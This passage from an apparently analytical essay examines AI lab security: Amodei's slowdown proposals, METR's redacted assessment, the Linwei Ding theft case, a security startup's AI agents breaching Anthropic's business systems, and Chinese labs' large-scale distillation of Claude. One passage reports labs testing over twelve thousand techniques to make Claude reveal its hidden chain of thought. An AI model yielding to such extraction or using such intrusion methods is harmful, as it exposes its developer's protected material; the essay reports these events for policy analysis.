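In September 2026 he went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. In an essay, Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His requests on China concerned only chips. The essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A year and a half earlier, he had not considered remote access an immediate concern.

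China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". A Chinese academic whom Stan cites pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. People's Daily Online made the same complaint in the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). State media have an obvious interest of their own, but the complaint does not come only from China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

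Anthropic has a commercial interest in government help. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and government help with security shifts part of the cost of guarding a private company's secrets to taxpayers. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, not to reject them. Its interest also varies by proposal. Rewards in government purchasing would probably benefit Anthropic, while binding security rules would cost it money, though less, relative to its size, than they would cost a small rival. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners based in China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. The ban presumably lost Anthropic customers, but also made it harder for rivals to distil Claude.

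Part 2, published at the end of November 2026, turns the plan for a slowdown into principles for a law. Companies would have to assess security and other risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei still wants to pursue cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills to tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

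That argument depends more on good security than the 2025 one did. If American labs slow down together, a spy who steals their latest methods has longer to use them before the labs develop newer ones.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

When a lab guards its methods more closely, outsiders are less able to check what it tells them. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

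The reason is plausible, because if a few lines of code can be worth $100 million, so can a paragraph explaining which lines made the difference. But the same reason could be used to withhold facts that are merely awkward for the company, and readers of the published version can't tell which kind of information was removed. In October Anthropic had said that it could require only narrow redactions and could not veto METR's reports. The redactions may have been short, but they removed the most important information.

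METR's staff did at least see the evidence, which is the purpose of the embedded evaluators Amodei wants every frontier lab to accept. These evaluators pose a small security problem, because each is one more person who knows the secrets, and Anthropic has tried since 2023 to limit how many people know them. One remedy would be for government experts with security clearances to read the redacted parts and report whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold them.

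## What is known about theft from AI companies

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public, confirmed case of China stealing an algorithmic secret from Anthropic or any other frontier lab. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, since a lab may not notice the theft of a few lines of code and has little reason to announce it. Several cases that partly resemble what Amodei described in March 2025 are public, though:

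| What happened | How well established it is | Bearing on Amodei's remark |
|---|---|---|
| A Google engineer copied designs for AI chips and data centres while starting a company in China | A jury convicted him of theft; he is appealing | The closest case, but a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state |
| An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recording device in a conference room | The engineer pleaded not guilty | Unclear before a trial |
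| Security startups got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion | Shows weakness, not espionage |
| Chinese labs trained their models on Claude's answers | Anthropic and three US agencies say so; China calls the accusations groundless | Slight, because the labs took outputs and not code |

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began setting up his own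 company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Some of that software could count as an algorithmic secret in a broad sense, since it helps Google use its chips more efficiently. But much of the material concerns hardware that a thief would first have to build, so it is very different from a training method that fits on one line. It is also unclear whether anyone in China ever used the material. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

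In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

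Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage under US law requires a link to a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's known connections were to Chinese companies. Prosecutors also cited his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads, which may be why the judge found no proof of intent "during the relevant period", in the words of Business Today (2026). In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

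On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

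In October, before the appeals were decided, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a startup incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

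Whether Ding was working for a state or for himself makes little difference to Google, but it matters more for Anthropic's argument. A state can send hackers and recruits to every lab at once, while a founder who wants a head start can take only what he has access to. The case still supports Amodei's worry about insiders, because Ding uploaded documents for about a year and was still working at Google when he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023.

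### Other insiders and two break-ins

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. A recorder could capture a method discussed aloud, so this case may be closer to what Amodei warned about than Ding's case is.

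American labs also accuse each other. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code. OpenAI denied the allegation. If true, it would be industrial espionage unconnected to China.

Two security startups reported intrusions at frontier labs in 2026: Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic. Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating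 the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

If a startup can do this, a state's hackers presumably can too. But labs probably guard weights and training code better than salary records, so the intrusion is weaker evidence about how secure those are. The internal messages are more worrying, because they could easily include a few lines of code or a sentence describing them.

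### What Chinese labs took from Claude

There is far more evidence of distillation, though most of the published detail comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

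Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. Anthropic traced the requests to particular labs by their internet addresses and other technical data. At Moonshot, some of the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

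Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. The two periods overlap, but if the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. If the June count was incomplete, the daily rate may have risen by less, or not at all.

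The September report gives figures for five labs, over periods of different lengths:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
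| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help develop its training infrastructure and study new model designs.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, got Claude's answers. Anthropic believes one of them was probably linked to the Chinese army, and says this user had uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek forwarded a Chinese technology company's documents, including the full specifications of a flagship AI programme. So the labs that were copying Claude also sent Chinese secrets to an American company, which a government would be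 unlikely to approve if it were directing the operation.

### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 three US intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, because a government can know about the practice and tolerate it without running a spying operation.

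Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But most of the twelve came out after R1's release in January 2025, and two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these newer models for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which alarmed investors. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI gives that model's weights away. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any one model, but they do not refute its main accusation, which Anthropic's data support.

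China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology.

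The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all call legitimate. The dispute is about how the Chinese labs got access, and the ministry's reported reply does not mention fake accounts or stolen credit cards. Its comparison with American firms is also weak where the Chinese models are open, because their makers publish them for others to use.

### Is distillation industrial espionage?

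In May 2026, Anthropic called distillation "systematic industrial espionage". The main argument for that description is that the labs hid what they were doing. The resellers opened accounts under false identities and paid with fake or stolen cards. Anthropic says MiniMax even set up a reselling service through a shell company with no visible link to itself. The service offered American models but none of MiniMax's own. The labs did this on a huge scale to build competing products.

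However, espionage normally means taking secrets, and Claude's answers are not secret. Anthropic sells them to anyone who accepts its terms and lives in a country it serves. The labs paid for at least some of their access, since the US advisory describes them buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The answers also don't reveal how Anthropic trained Claude.

Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's chain of thought, to hinder distillation, but several labs found ways to make Claude reveal the rest. One lab tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. "Espionage" is a fairer word for this, because the labs took something that Anthropic was keeping from them. But the hidden reasoning is still text that Claude wrote, and it contains neither Anthropic's training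 code nor Claude's weights.

The law is also unsettled. Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish news report on the Ding sanctions, notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade secret theft. Anthropic seems to agree, since it asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. In February it accused the labs only of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is closer to breach of contract than to spying. Paying with a stolen card is fraud rather than espionage, regardless of how the buyer uses the answers.

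Anthropic's language has changed considerably since January 2025, when Amodei called DeepSeek's innovations genuine and took no position on whether it had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". New evidence justifies some of the change. Anthropic can now point to traffic on its own systems, and Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek do not show that Amodei was wrong about DeepSeek's R1 model.

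The wider use of "espionage" also makes Amodei's March 2025 warning about stolen code look better confirmed than it is. The distillation campaigns make such theft somewhat more believable, because they show that Chinese labs are willing to deceive American companies to catch up, but they don't show that anyone has succeeded in stealing code.

### How much distillation has narrowed the lead

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks it would be about 18 months without distillation. By his estimate, distillation has gained Chinese labs nine to twelve months. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, that gain equals the gain from a secret method that makes training 2.8 to 4 times as efficient. Few single methods improve efficiency that much, so distillation may have reduced the American lead more than the theft of a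 typical algorithmic secret would.

Other sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's May paper is closer to the second view than one would expect from Chhabra's numbers, because Anthropic also credits Chinese labs' talent and their success in getting around chip controls. The paper's estimate that better policy could produce a 12-to-24-month lead assumes that Washington acts against both distillation and chip smuggling, so it does not separate their effects.

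The American lead has changed little. Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, performed close to American models seven to ten months older. Chhabra's estimate of the lead is almost the same, although Anthropic has since reported far more distillation of Claude. Distillation may have made up for a growing shortage of chips, in which case Chhabra could be right that the lead would otherwise have doubled, or it may help less than he thinks.

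A lab could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with Claude's answers and one without. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it gives no figures. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If they also hold up less well outside standard tests, the American lead is longer than test scores suggest.
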